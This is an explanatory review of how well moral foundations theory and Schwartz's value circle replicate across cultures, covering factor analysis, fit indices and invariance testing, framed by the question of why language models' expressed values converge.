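# How well the moral foundations and Schwartz value structures hold across cultures, and whether they can explain why AI models' values converge

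## The two theories and the question about AI models

Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic human values are psychological theories of what people care about. In moral foundations theory, moral concerns fall into a few kinds, such as care and loyalty. In Schwartz's theory, ten broad values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite each other. Both theories are meant to apply to people everywhere, and researchers have spent decades checking whether they fit people outside the Western samples that most of psychology relies on.

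The question now has a second use, because language models from different developers express rather similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored people and models on ten value dimensions and reduced the scores to a two-dimensional map. The people fell into five broad clusters. The models sat close together at the edge of the map regardless of developer, although the smaller open-source models were more scattered. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models and 47 people answered a Schwartz questionnaire and made decisions in a range of scenarios. The people's value profiles covered a wide region, while the models' profiles formed two compact clusters. Each model's point is an average over a whole category of scenarios, which would reduce scatter somewhat, so the contrast may be a little exaggerated. Such studies measure elicited values, which are the values a model expresses when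 someone questions it or gives it choices, without any claim about what lies behind them.

The similarity has limits. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it which ones people prefer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, getting ahead), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, getting along). The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and the team traced it to the pretrained models on which the reward models were built.

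One proposed explanation of the similarity, the inheritance explanation, also starts with pretraining. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in billions of documents that people wrote. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the probabilities in those predictions implicitly depend on the values that guided the writers. The explanation also assumes that writers everywhere share one underlying pattern of values. Different companies may collect different documents, but every collection would then contain that pattern and every model would learn it. If people have no common pattern, the models' similarity must have another cause. The two theories are the obvious candidates for what the pattern might be.

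### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, proposed that people are born prepared to feel quick flashes of approval or disapproval at certain social events, and that each culture builds its own virtues on these reactions. To identify the events, they took five works (two on human universals, two on cultural differences, one on the precursors of morality in other primates), listed the situations that people or chimpanzees clearly judge good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity as a fourth based on separate research, including their own. Loyalty to one's group, which later became a standard foundation, appears only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

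One of the five works was an article by Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky, a forerunner of the theory of the value circle. The two theories therefore partly share an origin, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently.

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) sets out the five foundations in the form most researchers have used. Each is a response to a problem that human ancestors faced for a very long time, and modern life triggers it in ways that have little to do with that problem.

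| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Modern triggers | Typical emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Kindness |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, a broken vending machine | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
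| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Purity (also "sanctity") | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, sexual conduct that people regard as deviant | Disgust | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups and institutions together.

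The foundations are a shared base on which cultures build different moralities. Graham and colleagues compare them to five stone platforms that are the same at each of a hundred sites around the world. People at each site put up different buildings from local materials, and might raise a tall temple on one platform while the others decay. By "innate" they mean organized in advance of experience, and they allow that experience can revise much of that organization. This matters for the inheritance explanation because models learn from text written by adults, whose cultures have already shaped their morality.

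Critics complained that the list was arbitrary. Graham and colleagues answered with five criteria for calling something a foundation, taking as their guide the long debate over how many basic emotions there are:

1. People commonly raise the concern when they judge third parties, whose actions have no direct consequences for them. Gossip is a good place to look, and an issue that never turns up in gossip is a doubtful foundation.
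2. Violations set off an automatic emotional evaluation. A photograph or a one-sentence story should be enough to produce it.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not appear in all of them. Hunter-gatherer societies carry extra weight here. WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) carry less, because they have narrowed what counts as moral.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, such as precursors in other primates or an early appearance in children. Infants, for example, dislike puppets that harm other puppets.
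5. An evolutionary model, preferably one that already exists, shows how the trait helped those who had it. For fairness the model is reciprocal altruism, the theory of how trading favours can pay.

The criteria came nine years after the first list, and not all of the original foundations meet them. According to the theorists' own table of evidence, nobody had shown purity in infants or other primates, or authority in infants. A new candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list, and questionnaire data bear most directly on this requirement. Even within the team, one member, Ravi Iyer, questioned whether separating loyalty from authority was useful.

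Researchers usually measure the moral foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-1, which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes its 30 items as divided into two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the second, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as the purity item "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". A short form has 20 items. Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, which raised the number of foundations to six and required a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2.

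### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Schwartz's theory covers more than morality. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives, so pleasure and ambition are values just as kindness is. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), he and Bilsky reported that the same seven types of value emerged in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz used evidence from 20 countries to ask what human values contain, whether one list can cover them all, whether they mean the same to different groups and how they relate to one another.

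Schwartz derives the ten values in the resulting theory from three requirements that every human population has to meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others, because neither interaction nor groups would last if people acted on them. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, with examples of the specific values that Schwartz gives for each in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*.

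| Value | Central goal | Examples | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | A varied life, daring | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life | On the border of openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Self-enhancement |
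| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Wealth, authority | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Social order, family security | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of what would upset others or break norms | Politeness, obedient | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Devout, humble | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Helpful, honest | Self-transcendence |
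| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |

Universalism then borders on self-direction, which closes the circle. Schwartz concedes in *Basic Human Values* that it is impossible to settle for good whether the ten values cover everything. Some evidence suggests they come close. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey might be missing, and these correlated as expected with the existing values and did not reveal an eleventh basic value.

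The order of the values comes from what happens when people act on them. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence conflict. Success also tends to bring status, so achievement and power go together. Novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation and tradition conflict. Comparing all the pairs this way arranges the values in a circle, where values close together have similar motives and values far apart have conflicting ones. Two broad oppositions summarize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

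From the start, Schwartz presented the circle of values as a continuum, like the circle of colours, and called his division of it into ten values "arbitrary". Hardly anyone built on this idea, but twenty years later Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into nineteen values. They split self-direction into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action, and universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance. They also split power, security, conformity and benevolence in two, and made humility and face (protecting one's public image) separate values.

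There were practical reasons to divide the ten values into nineteen. Research in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who valued the security of society saw immigration as harmful, whereas concern for personal security did not predict this view. A single security score would have hidden the difference. Schwartz had also chosen varied items to cover each broad value, so items for the same value were only weakly related to each other, and some overlapped with neighbouring values. Researchers can still combine the nineteen values into the original ten, or into the four higher-order values.

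Two questionnaires dominate this research. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate 56 or 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Each value has a short gloss, such as "correcting injustice, care for the weak" for social justice. People with little schooling find this hard. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is more concrete and less direct. Each item describes a person, such as one who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents choose one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers infer respondents' values from the people they say they resemble. The PVQ has a 40-item form and a 21-item form (PVQ-21) made for the European Social Survey. Measuring the nineteen values required a new set of 57 items, three for each value.

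### Structure and priorities

Two people can have very different value priorities, meaning how important each value is to them relative to the others, and still share a value structure, the pattern of which values go together and which conflict. On one of these questionnaires, one person might put power first and benevolence near the bottom, while the other does the reverse. If they share a structure, power lies close to achievement and across the circle from benevolence for both of them. Pursuing power tends to get in the way of benevolence, and vice versa.

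Priorities and structure also need different data. One person's ratings are enough to show that person's priorities. To find a structure, researchers usually look at how ratings vary together across many people, so they need respondents who differ. The same is true for language models, and the reports that models resemble one another are mostly about priorities. A shared circle would not by itself determine which value ranks first in a model. Human priorities may also have a common core. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found considerable consensus across cultures on which values matter more than others. Either this consensus or the circle could hold without the other.

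The two theories also make different claims about structure. Schwartz's theory holds that values follow the same order around a circle in every culture. It matters little if neighbours such as conformity and tradition blur together in some country, because borders on a continuum are drawn for convenience. Finding power next to universalism would be a much more serious problem. Moral foundations theory has no circle, and Atari and colleagues treat cultural variation in how the foundations relate to one another as consistent with the theory. But the foundations must be separate kinds of concern, so results where people's answers do not distinguish them count against the theory.

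Graham and colleagues commit only to there being more than one moral foundation, and they expect a foundation to lapse in some cultures. A bad result in one country can therefore count against the questionnaire or the current list of foundations without undermining the basic idea. That flexibility is reasonable in a young theory, but it makes the foundations harder to use as an explanation of anything else. Someone who argues that language models inherited them has to say which ones, and show that people in very different places have them in a form that comes through in what they say and write.

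## How a value structure is tested across countries

Suppose a team wants to know whether people in Peru, Thailand and Morocco distinguish the five moral foundations. It translates the questionnaire, collects answers in each country and calculates how strongly every pair of items correlates. It then fits a statistical model to each country's correlations and compares the results. The team can make mistakes at every step, and an early mistake can look like a cultural difference in the final comparison.

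Teams usually check a translation by having a second translator turn it back into the original language. This catches plain errors but can miss a change in connotation. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "talkative", a common marker of extraversion that can have a negative meaning in Portuguese, Samoan or German. Sociable people might then deny being talkative, and the item would correlate less with the other extraversion items for reasons unrelated to personality. Teams can rewrite items to suit local life or develop a new questionnaire locally, but the more they change, the harder it is to argue that people in two countries answered the same question.

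Differences between countries' results can also come from the samples. Students in two countries may differ in reading ability or economic opportunity, and either could change how they answer. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, urge researchers to include more than two countries, because a difference between two has too many possible explanations. They also recommend samples of more than 200 people.

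If the five foundations are separate concerns, purity items should correlate more strongly with each other than with loyalty items, and the same should hold for every other pair of foundations. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the 190 correlations among the twenty items fit this pattern.

### The factor model

The model treats each answer as a sum:

$$\text{item} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{factor} + \text{error}$$

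The factor is what the researchers want to measure but cannot observe, such as how much someone cares about purity. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the factor rises by one, so an item with a loading near zero has little to do with the factor. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose factor score is zero. It is high for items that nearly everyone endorses, and among people who habitually give high ratings. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, including misreadings and anything specific to that item.

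Researchers decide in advance which items load on which factor, usually one factor per item, and they normally let the factors correlate. These decisions limit the correlations the model can produce. If two items each have a standardized loading of 0.7 on the same factor, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they load on different factors that correlate at 0.5, they should correlate at half that, or about 0.25. Software then searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring the predicted correlations closest to the data.

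Sometimes the search never settles on a solution, in which case the model "does not converge", or it settles on an impossible one. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 between any two care items, 0.40 between any two fairness items, and 0.44 between any care item and any fairness item. With equal loadings, the model can reproduce these correlations only if the two factors correlate at 0.44 / 0.40 = 1.1, but no correlation can exceed 1. Such answers give no evidence that care and fairness are separate, so the researchers have probably asked for too many factors.

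A small sample or a poorly performing item can also leave a model without a valid solution, so a single case proves little. Repeated cases are harder to dismiss, and they were a major problem when researchers tried the short form of the MFQ-1 in 27 countries. Fit can't be assessed without a valid solution, so a table of fit statistics that covers only the countries where the model had one makes the model look better than it is.

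### Judging fit

When the model does run, its fit can be measured with the chi-square statistic, the oldest such measure, which grows with the gap between the observed and predicted relations among items. If the model is right, chi-square should be close to the model's degrees of freedom, the number of observed quantities minus the number of estimated ones. For example, twenty items have 210 variances and covariances. A model with five correlated factors uses 50 estimates to reproduce them, which leaves 160 degrees of freedom.

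Chi-square has an awkward property. Every model simplifies reality, and with a large enough sample the test will reject any of them. Researchers therefore rely mostly on three other indices. *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM* (2023) gives the formulas for two of them, which look like this when chi-square exceeds the degrees of freedom (*df*) and *n* is the number of respondents:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}} \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{n \times df_{\text{model}}}}$$

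The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which no items correlate. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. By the usual cutoffs, a model fits well if its CFI is at least .95, its RMSEA is at most .06 and its SRMR is at most .08.

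In an invented example with 400 respondents, a model has a chi-square of 300 on 160 degrees of freedom, and the baseline model has a chi-square of 2,190 on 190. Subtracting the degrees of freedom gives a misfit of 140 for the model and 2,000 for the baseline. The CFI is 1 − 140/2,000 = .93, which misses its cutoff, while the RMSEA is .047, which passes comfortably. If the items had been more weakly related, so that the baseline misfit was 1,000 instead of 2,000, the CFI would fall to .86 and the RMSEA would stay the same. Questionnaires with deliberately varied items, like Schwartz's, can therefore have a low CFI even when the model's own misfit is modest.

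Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler derived the cutoffs in 1999 from a narrow set of simulations, all with three factors and 15 items (Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner, 2025, *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*). They warned against applying the numbers everywhere, but their article had more than 95,000 citations by the time Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner published *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (2023).

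That paper reviews earlier simulations in which the indices depended on much besides whether the model was correct. When a model was wrong, adding items generally worsened the CFI and SRMR but improved the RMSEA. Stronger loadings worsened a wrong model's RMSEA and SRMR, so a questionnaire that measures its factors more precisely may be less likely to pass. Estimation methods designed for ordered answer categories tended to give better CFI and RMSEA values than the standard method, whether or not the model was correct.

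The proposed remedy is to set cutoffs for each study. Researchers simulate many datasets that resemble their own, some from a population where the model is right and some from one where it is wrong by a stated amount. They then choose the cutoff that best separates the two. They still have to decide for themselves how wrong a model must be before they reject it. The dispute matters most when a model's fit is close to the cutoff. Researchers can conclude little from a CFI of .93 instead of .95 alone, but a CFI of .70 would be acceptable only in an unusual setting.

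### Comparing countries

A good fit in each country separately does not show that the questionnaire measures the same thing in all of them. To check this, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once and require more and more of it to be equal. The three standard levels of measurement invariance are:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Saying that the same factors appear in each country |
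| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how factors relate to each other or to something else, such as whether purity goes with religiosity more strongly in one country |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing countries' average scores on a factor |

A numerical example shows why intercepts need to be equal. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, with an average factor score of 1.5 in both, and a purity item has a loading of 0.8 in both. In the first country the item's intercept is 2.0, so the average answer is 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.2. In the second the intercept is 2.5, perhaps because people there tend to agree with statements in general, so the average answer is 3.7. The half-point gap comes entirely from the intercepts, but someone who assumed they were equal would conclude that the second country scores 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 higher on the factor.

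At each step, researchers check how much the fit worsens. A common rule is that the CFI should fall by no more than .01, although some methodologists would allow .02 at the metric step when there are more than ten groups. *Cross-language validation of COVID-19 Compliance Scale in 28 languages* adds limits for the other indices, including a rise of less than .015 in the RMSEA. Fischer and Karl note that none of these limits is universally accepted.

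Fischer and Karl work through the procedure with answers from 2,090 employees in Brazil and New Zealand, who reported how often they helped colleagues and how often they suggested improvements at work. Requiring equal loadings across the two countries did not change the CFI. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it by .009, just inside the limit, although a chi-square test rejected equal intercepts. But the model had not fitted well even before these constraints, with a CFI of .94 and an RMSEA of .086, so they warn against trusting the later steps, which test only how much the fit changes.

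Scalar invariance is rare. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on personality measures, including measures of values, and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. A lack of scalar invariance undermines rankings of countries by how much they value something, but the same factors, with the same loadings, could still exist everywhere.

### More lenient versions of the factor test

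Because exact equality fails so often, methodologists have developed ways to relax it. The simplest is partial invariance, which requires equality for some items (at least two per factor) and lets the others differ. More complex methods relax different parts of the model, so passing under one is not equivalent to passing under another.

Exploratory structural equation modelling lets each item load on more than one factor. This suits the Schwartz circle, where an item about respecting customs might reasonably reflect some conformity as well as tradition. If each item can load on only one factor, that overlap inflates the estimated correlation between the two factors. Letting items load on several factors reduces this bias. In the Brazil and New Zealand data, it also reduced the RMSEA from .086 to .076. The method can fail to converge in samples of fewer than about 200, and because it is more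 flexible, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model.

The alignment method is meant for comparing many countries. With 50 countries, there are 1,225 pairs to compare for every item, and some differences are almost certain to turn up. *IRT studies of many groups* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2014) describes a procedure that starts from the configural model, which doesn't require loadings or intercepts to be equal across countries. The software then sets the factor's average and spread in each country to minimize the overall differences in loadings and intercepts, weighted so that a few large differences count for less than many medium ones.

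In the purity example, alignment works if only one of four purity items has the raised intercept. It then gives the two countries the same average on the factor and flags the odd item. If three of the four have raised intercepts, the simplest solution is to give the second country a higher average and flag the one sound item. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that the method finds the solution with the most invariance, which need not be the true one.

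As a "rough rule of thumb", they suggest that alignment results may be trustworthy if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Above that, they recommend a simulation to check whether the method can recover the right averages. In their own example, a civics test that students in 14 countries took in two different surveys, 22% differed, and a simulation supported the comparison. Alignment can support comparisons of averages, but it cannot show that the factors were right, because an aligned model always fits exactly as well as the configural model it started from. This limit applies to the evidence for the MFQ-2 that comes from alignment.

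Approximate invariance tests use Bayesian statistics to check whether loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across countries, rather than exactly equal. Researchers specify in advance that the differences between countries should average zero and vary only slightly. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to the questionnaire for Schwartz's nineteen values in eight countries and established scalar invariance for all nineteen. An earlier exact test of the same data had established it for ten, in some cases only partially or in only some of the countries.

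For sixteen of the values, Cieciuch and colleagues allowed a variance of 0.01, which means that about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed at that setting but passed when they doubled the variance. They ask whether such settings are too liberal. The data had not changed, so the nine extra values passed only because the definition of "the same" was looser, and readers have to decide whether differences of that size matter for their own comparison.

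### Maps and how to compare them

Researchers have often tested Schwartz's circle in another way, by drawing a map. In multidimensional scaling, each item or value is a point, and the software arranges the points so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. It starts with a rough arrangement, compares the distances with the correlations, moves the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until it can do no better. In a common version only the order of the correlations counts: the most strongly correlated pair should be the closest, the next pair the second closest, and so on. The remaining mismatch is called stress:

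$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d - \hat{d})^2}{\sum d^2}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two points on the map, and *d̂* is the nearest value that would put all the distances in the right order, so stress is zero when the distances are already in that order.

The researchers then check whether items for the same value fall in the same region and whether the regions follow the predicted order. This leaves room for judgement, because someone who draws the borders after seeing the points can often bend one around a stray item.

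Using only the order makes the test forgiving, as these invented correlations show:

| Pair of values | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Universalism and power | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Benevolence and power | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The pairs rank in the same order in both countries, so one map fits both perfectly, with power far from the other two values. But people who rate power highly tend to rate the other two low in country A and not in country B. With ten values, the order restricts the map much more than with three, but values on opposite sides are still only the least alike in the set and need not conflict. Researchers often centre the ratings before drawing the map, which changes the correlations and creates other problems.

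Two maps with the same structure can also look quite different on the page, because turning, flipping or enlarging a map does not change the relative distances between its points. Procrustes rotation turns, flips and resizes one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. Researchers then measure how far apart the matching points remain.

The same technique works for tables of factor loadings, where the usual measure of similarity is Tucker's phi. For two lists of loadings, *x* and *y*, it is

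$$\phi = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \sum y^2}}$$

By convention, a phi above .85 indicates fair similarity and one above .95 means that the factors are equivalent, though these cutoffs have no formal significance test. Phi can be high even when the loadings differ noticeably between countries. For example, if two items load on a factor at 0.7 and 0.5 in one country and at 0.5 and 0.7 in the other, phi is still about .95, even though the items have switched order.

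The results also depend heavily on the target of the rotation. If researchers rotate every country's structure towards that of the United States because the questionnaire comes from there, they treat the American structure as correct. Rotating towards an average of all the countries avoids this, but a few badly fitting countries can distort the average.

Fischer and Karl call this kind of factor comparison the least rigorous of the methods they cover. In their own data, the result depended on the measure used. After rotation, the Brazilian and New Zealand factors had phi values of .97 and .98, which would count as equivalent, but the plain correlations between the two sets of loadings, a stricter index, were only .81 and .89. The same answers had produced a doubtful fit in the confirmatory model.

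### Why the two kinds of result do not compare

Map tests and factor tests differ in what they test as well as in how strict they are. Suppose conformity and tradition are so closely related in some country that a factor model estimates their correlation at 1.1. The factor test fails, because a correlation can't exceed 1. On a map, the two values appear at almost the same point, but the order around the circle is unchanged, so the researchers report that the circle replicated.

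Scalar invariance is a demanding standard for measurement, but it does not establish that countries share a value structure. The usual invariance tests let the correlations between factors differ from country to country, so a questionnaire could reach scalar invariance even if power were next to universalism in one country and opposite it in another. Cieciuch and colleagues fitted a separate model for each value, so their result would have been the same if the values had formed a circle in a different order, or no circle at all.

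The finding that Schwartz's circle replicated and the finding that the five moral foundations factors failed come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would put both theories through the same test, and the Schwartz values look less secure under factor analysis. Cieciuch and colleagues report that factor analyses of the PVQ-21 in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values, because some neighbouring values had to be merged. Mapping how closely items relate, as is done for the Schwartz circle, would be too easy a test for moral foundations theory. The map could show care items near fairness items, and loyalty, authority and purity items further away, whether people had five separate foundations or only two.

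## Tests of the five-factor moral foundations model

The original evidence for five factors came from visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website where people fill in questionnaires and get feedback on their morality. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) used 34,476 people's answers to the MFQ-1 to compare models with one to six factors and a hierarchical model that grouped five factors as individualizing or binding. The model with five correlated factors fitted best.

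The five-factor model fit better than the other candidates, but it did not clearly fit well. Zakharin and Bates (2021) point out in *Remapping the foundations of morality* that its RMSEA of .046 passed the usual cutoff, while its CFI of .824 fell far short of .95. Weakly related items can lower the CFI, so a low CFI alone is not enough to reject the model. However, Zakharin and Bates knew of no later study in which the fit was satisfactory either.

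The sample was also narrow. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, who later tested the questionnaire themselves, calculated that 94.7% of the respondents came from Western industrialized democracies. The other 5.3%, roughly 1,800 people, came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Everyone answered in English, and even the South Asian respondents had sought out an American academic website about morality.

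Zakharin and Bates list how well the five-factor model fit the data in other studies of the 30-item questionnaire. The table combines their list with results from two of their own samples.

| Sample | People | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, YourMorals.org | 413 | .876 | .043 |
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | .850 | .104 |
| Latin America, YourMorals.org | 411 | .841 | .039 |
| South Asia, YourMorals.org | 299 | .838 | .042 |
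| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | .829 | .063 |
| United States, YourMorals.org | 26,014 | .824 | .048 |
| Western Europe, YourMorals.org | 1,670 | .811 | .046 |
| United Kingdom, online | 322 | .77 | .080 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | .749 | .078 |
| United Kingdom, students and locals | 2,039 | .724 | .074 |
| Hungary, students | 403 | .681 | .091 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | .681 | .068 |
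| Sweden, students | 540 | .679 | .072 |
| China, students | 452 | .607 | .103 |

The model's fit does not consistently worsen with distance from the West. Swedish students have one of the lowest CFIs, and the model fits South Asian visitors to YourMorals.org better than it fits the Finnish national sample. CFIs for the website's visitors are between .81 and .88 wherever they live. Perhaps people who read English and enjoy questionnaires about morality answer more in line with the theory than others in their countries, although the New Zealand result shows that an ordinary national sample can fit the model equally well.

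The table also shows why some researchers say that the five factors replicated and others say that they failed. Five factors can "replicate" in the sense of fitting better than two, even where neither model describes the answers well. Yilmaz, Harma and colleagues reported a successful replication in *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in Turkey*. Another team later found that five factors fitted better than the alternatives in three Turkish samples, but that no model fitted adequately.

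### The 27-country test

Iurino and Saucier wanted to test the model in samples more representative of the world's population. They used data from the Survey of World Views, which surveyed people online at universities and colleges in 33 countries in 2012. Those countries held about two thirds of the world's population. They dropped the countries with fewer than 100 respondents, leaving 27 countries and 8,055 people. The survey had room only for the 20-item form, which has four items per foundation, two about moral relevance and two asking for agreement with a statement.

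They split the countries at random into three sets of nine, each with countries from the major world regions. If the standard model failed in the first set, they would revise it there and test the revision in the second, then repeat the process with the third. Testing each revision on new countries guards against the common mistake of adjusting a model until it fits and then presenting the fit as evidence.

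| Set | Countries | Model tested | Valid solution in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argentina, Germany, Greece, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Taiwan, Turkey, United States | Standard five factors | 0 of 9 |
| 2 | Canada, China, Morocco, Nepal, Peru, Spain, Tanzania, Thailand, Ukraine | Revised five factors | 6 of 9 |
| 3 | Bangladesh, Brazil, England, Ethiopia, Japan, Mexico, Philippines, Poland, Singapore | Revised again | 3 of 9 |

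In all nine countries of the first set, at least one estimated correlation between factors was above 1, which usually means that the model has too many factors for the data. The set included the United States and Germany, so non-Western respondents cannot fully explain the failure.

To revise the model, Iurino and Saucier standardized the answers within each country so that differences between countries' averages could not produce factors. They then pooled the nine countries and rotated the factors towards the loadings from 2011. By their count, only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. Three of the four care items loaded on the same factor as the fairness items.

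The items for loyalty, authority and purity grouped largely by question format. Six agreement items from all three foundations formed one factor. Four relevance items, about betrayal, authority, decency and disgust, formed another. The remaining two relevance items, about love of country and respect for traditions, loaded most strongly on a third. How respondents used each answer scale seems to have mattered at least as much as the differences between the three foundations.

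The revised model let items load on any factor where they had reached .30 in the first set. It ran in six of the next nine countries. In Morocco the CFI was .951, which passes the usual cutoff, but in the other five it lay between .79 and .88. Iurino and Saucier then tested measurement invariance across the six:

| Level | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | .870 | .065 |
| Metric | .819 | .072 |
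| Scalar | .621 | .100 |

Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by .051, and also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further .198. Both drops are far beyond the usual limit of .01 per step, so the short form can't be used to rank countries by their average scores.

Before turning to the third set, they removed the extra loadings of one unstable fairness item. This version gave valid solutions only in Brazil, Ethiopia and Singapore, with CFIs between .77 and .85. It didn't converge in Mexico, and it again gave impossible solutions in Bangladesh, England, Japan and Poland. Even the three valid solutions give the theory little support, because the factors in the revised model no longer matched the five foundations.

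Iurino and Saucier give several reasons why the test might have been too hard. Their respondents took part for money, whereas the visitors to YourMorals.org were curious about the subject. Everyone saw the items in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighbouring items. Their country samples ranged from 139 to 411 people, and they suggest that samples of more than 1,000 might have helped. They also tried to add two factors for the question formats, but the short form had only two items per format for each foundation, which was too few to estimate the larger model.

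Iurino and Saucier also have a good reply to some of these objections. Saucier and other co-authors had tested different questionnaires on the same respondents. A model of "social axioms", which are general beliefs about how the world works, gave impossible solutions in only two countries, and a six-factor personality questionnaire also did better than the MFQ-1. This makes it hard to blame the MFQ-1's results on unmotivated respondents or small samples alone. Iurino and Saucier suspect that the questionnaires' origins matter, because an international team developed the social axioms from the outset, while the MFQ-1 was developed in the West and was then used elsewhere.

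The comparison does not rule out that the short form is at fault, because the other questionnaires had different items. But defenders of the theory can't easily dismiss the 27-country test for using the short form, because it met Haidt's own minimum length. He wrote on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that he and his colleagues would not endorse any version shorter than 20 items.

### A contrary result from 30 societies

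Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019). They compared WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups using data from 30 societies and reported that the same five factors appeared in both. The model fitted well in each group, and better than a two-factor model. Zakharin and Bates report a CFI of .94 for both groups, higher than any figure in the table of 30-item results.

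The two teams analysed answers from separate projects, though some countries, including the United States, appear in both datasets. According to Zakharin and Bates, the 30-society data came from Many Labs 2, in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments.

The teams may also have used different questions. Atari and colleagues describe the questionnaire in the 30-society study as the 20-item form, but Zakharin and Bates list it as the 15 relevance items from the long form, with no agreement items. If Zakharin and Bates are right, that would explain much of the conflict. Differences in question format distorted the factors in the 27-country study, which cannot happen in a questionnaire with only one format.

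Chinese data support this reading. A five-factor model of the relevance items alone had a CFI of .93 in two Chinese samples totaling 761 people. The CFI was .607 in Zakharin and Bates's Chinese sample, which answered both kinds of item. The respondents also differed, so item format may not explain the whole gap. Fitting the relevance items alone is also a more limited result, because it does not show whether people who rate disgusting acts as morally relevant also condemn them.

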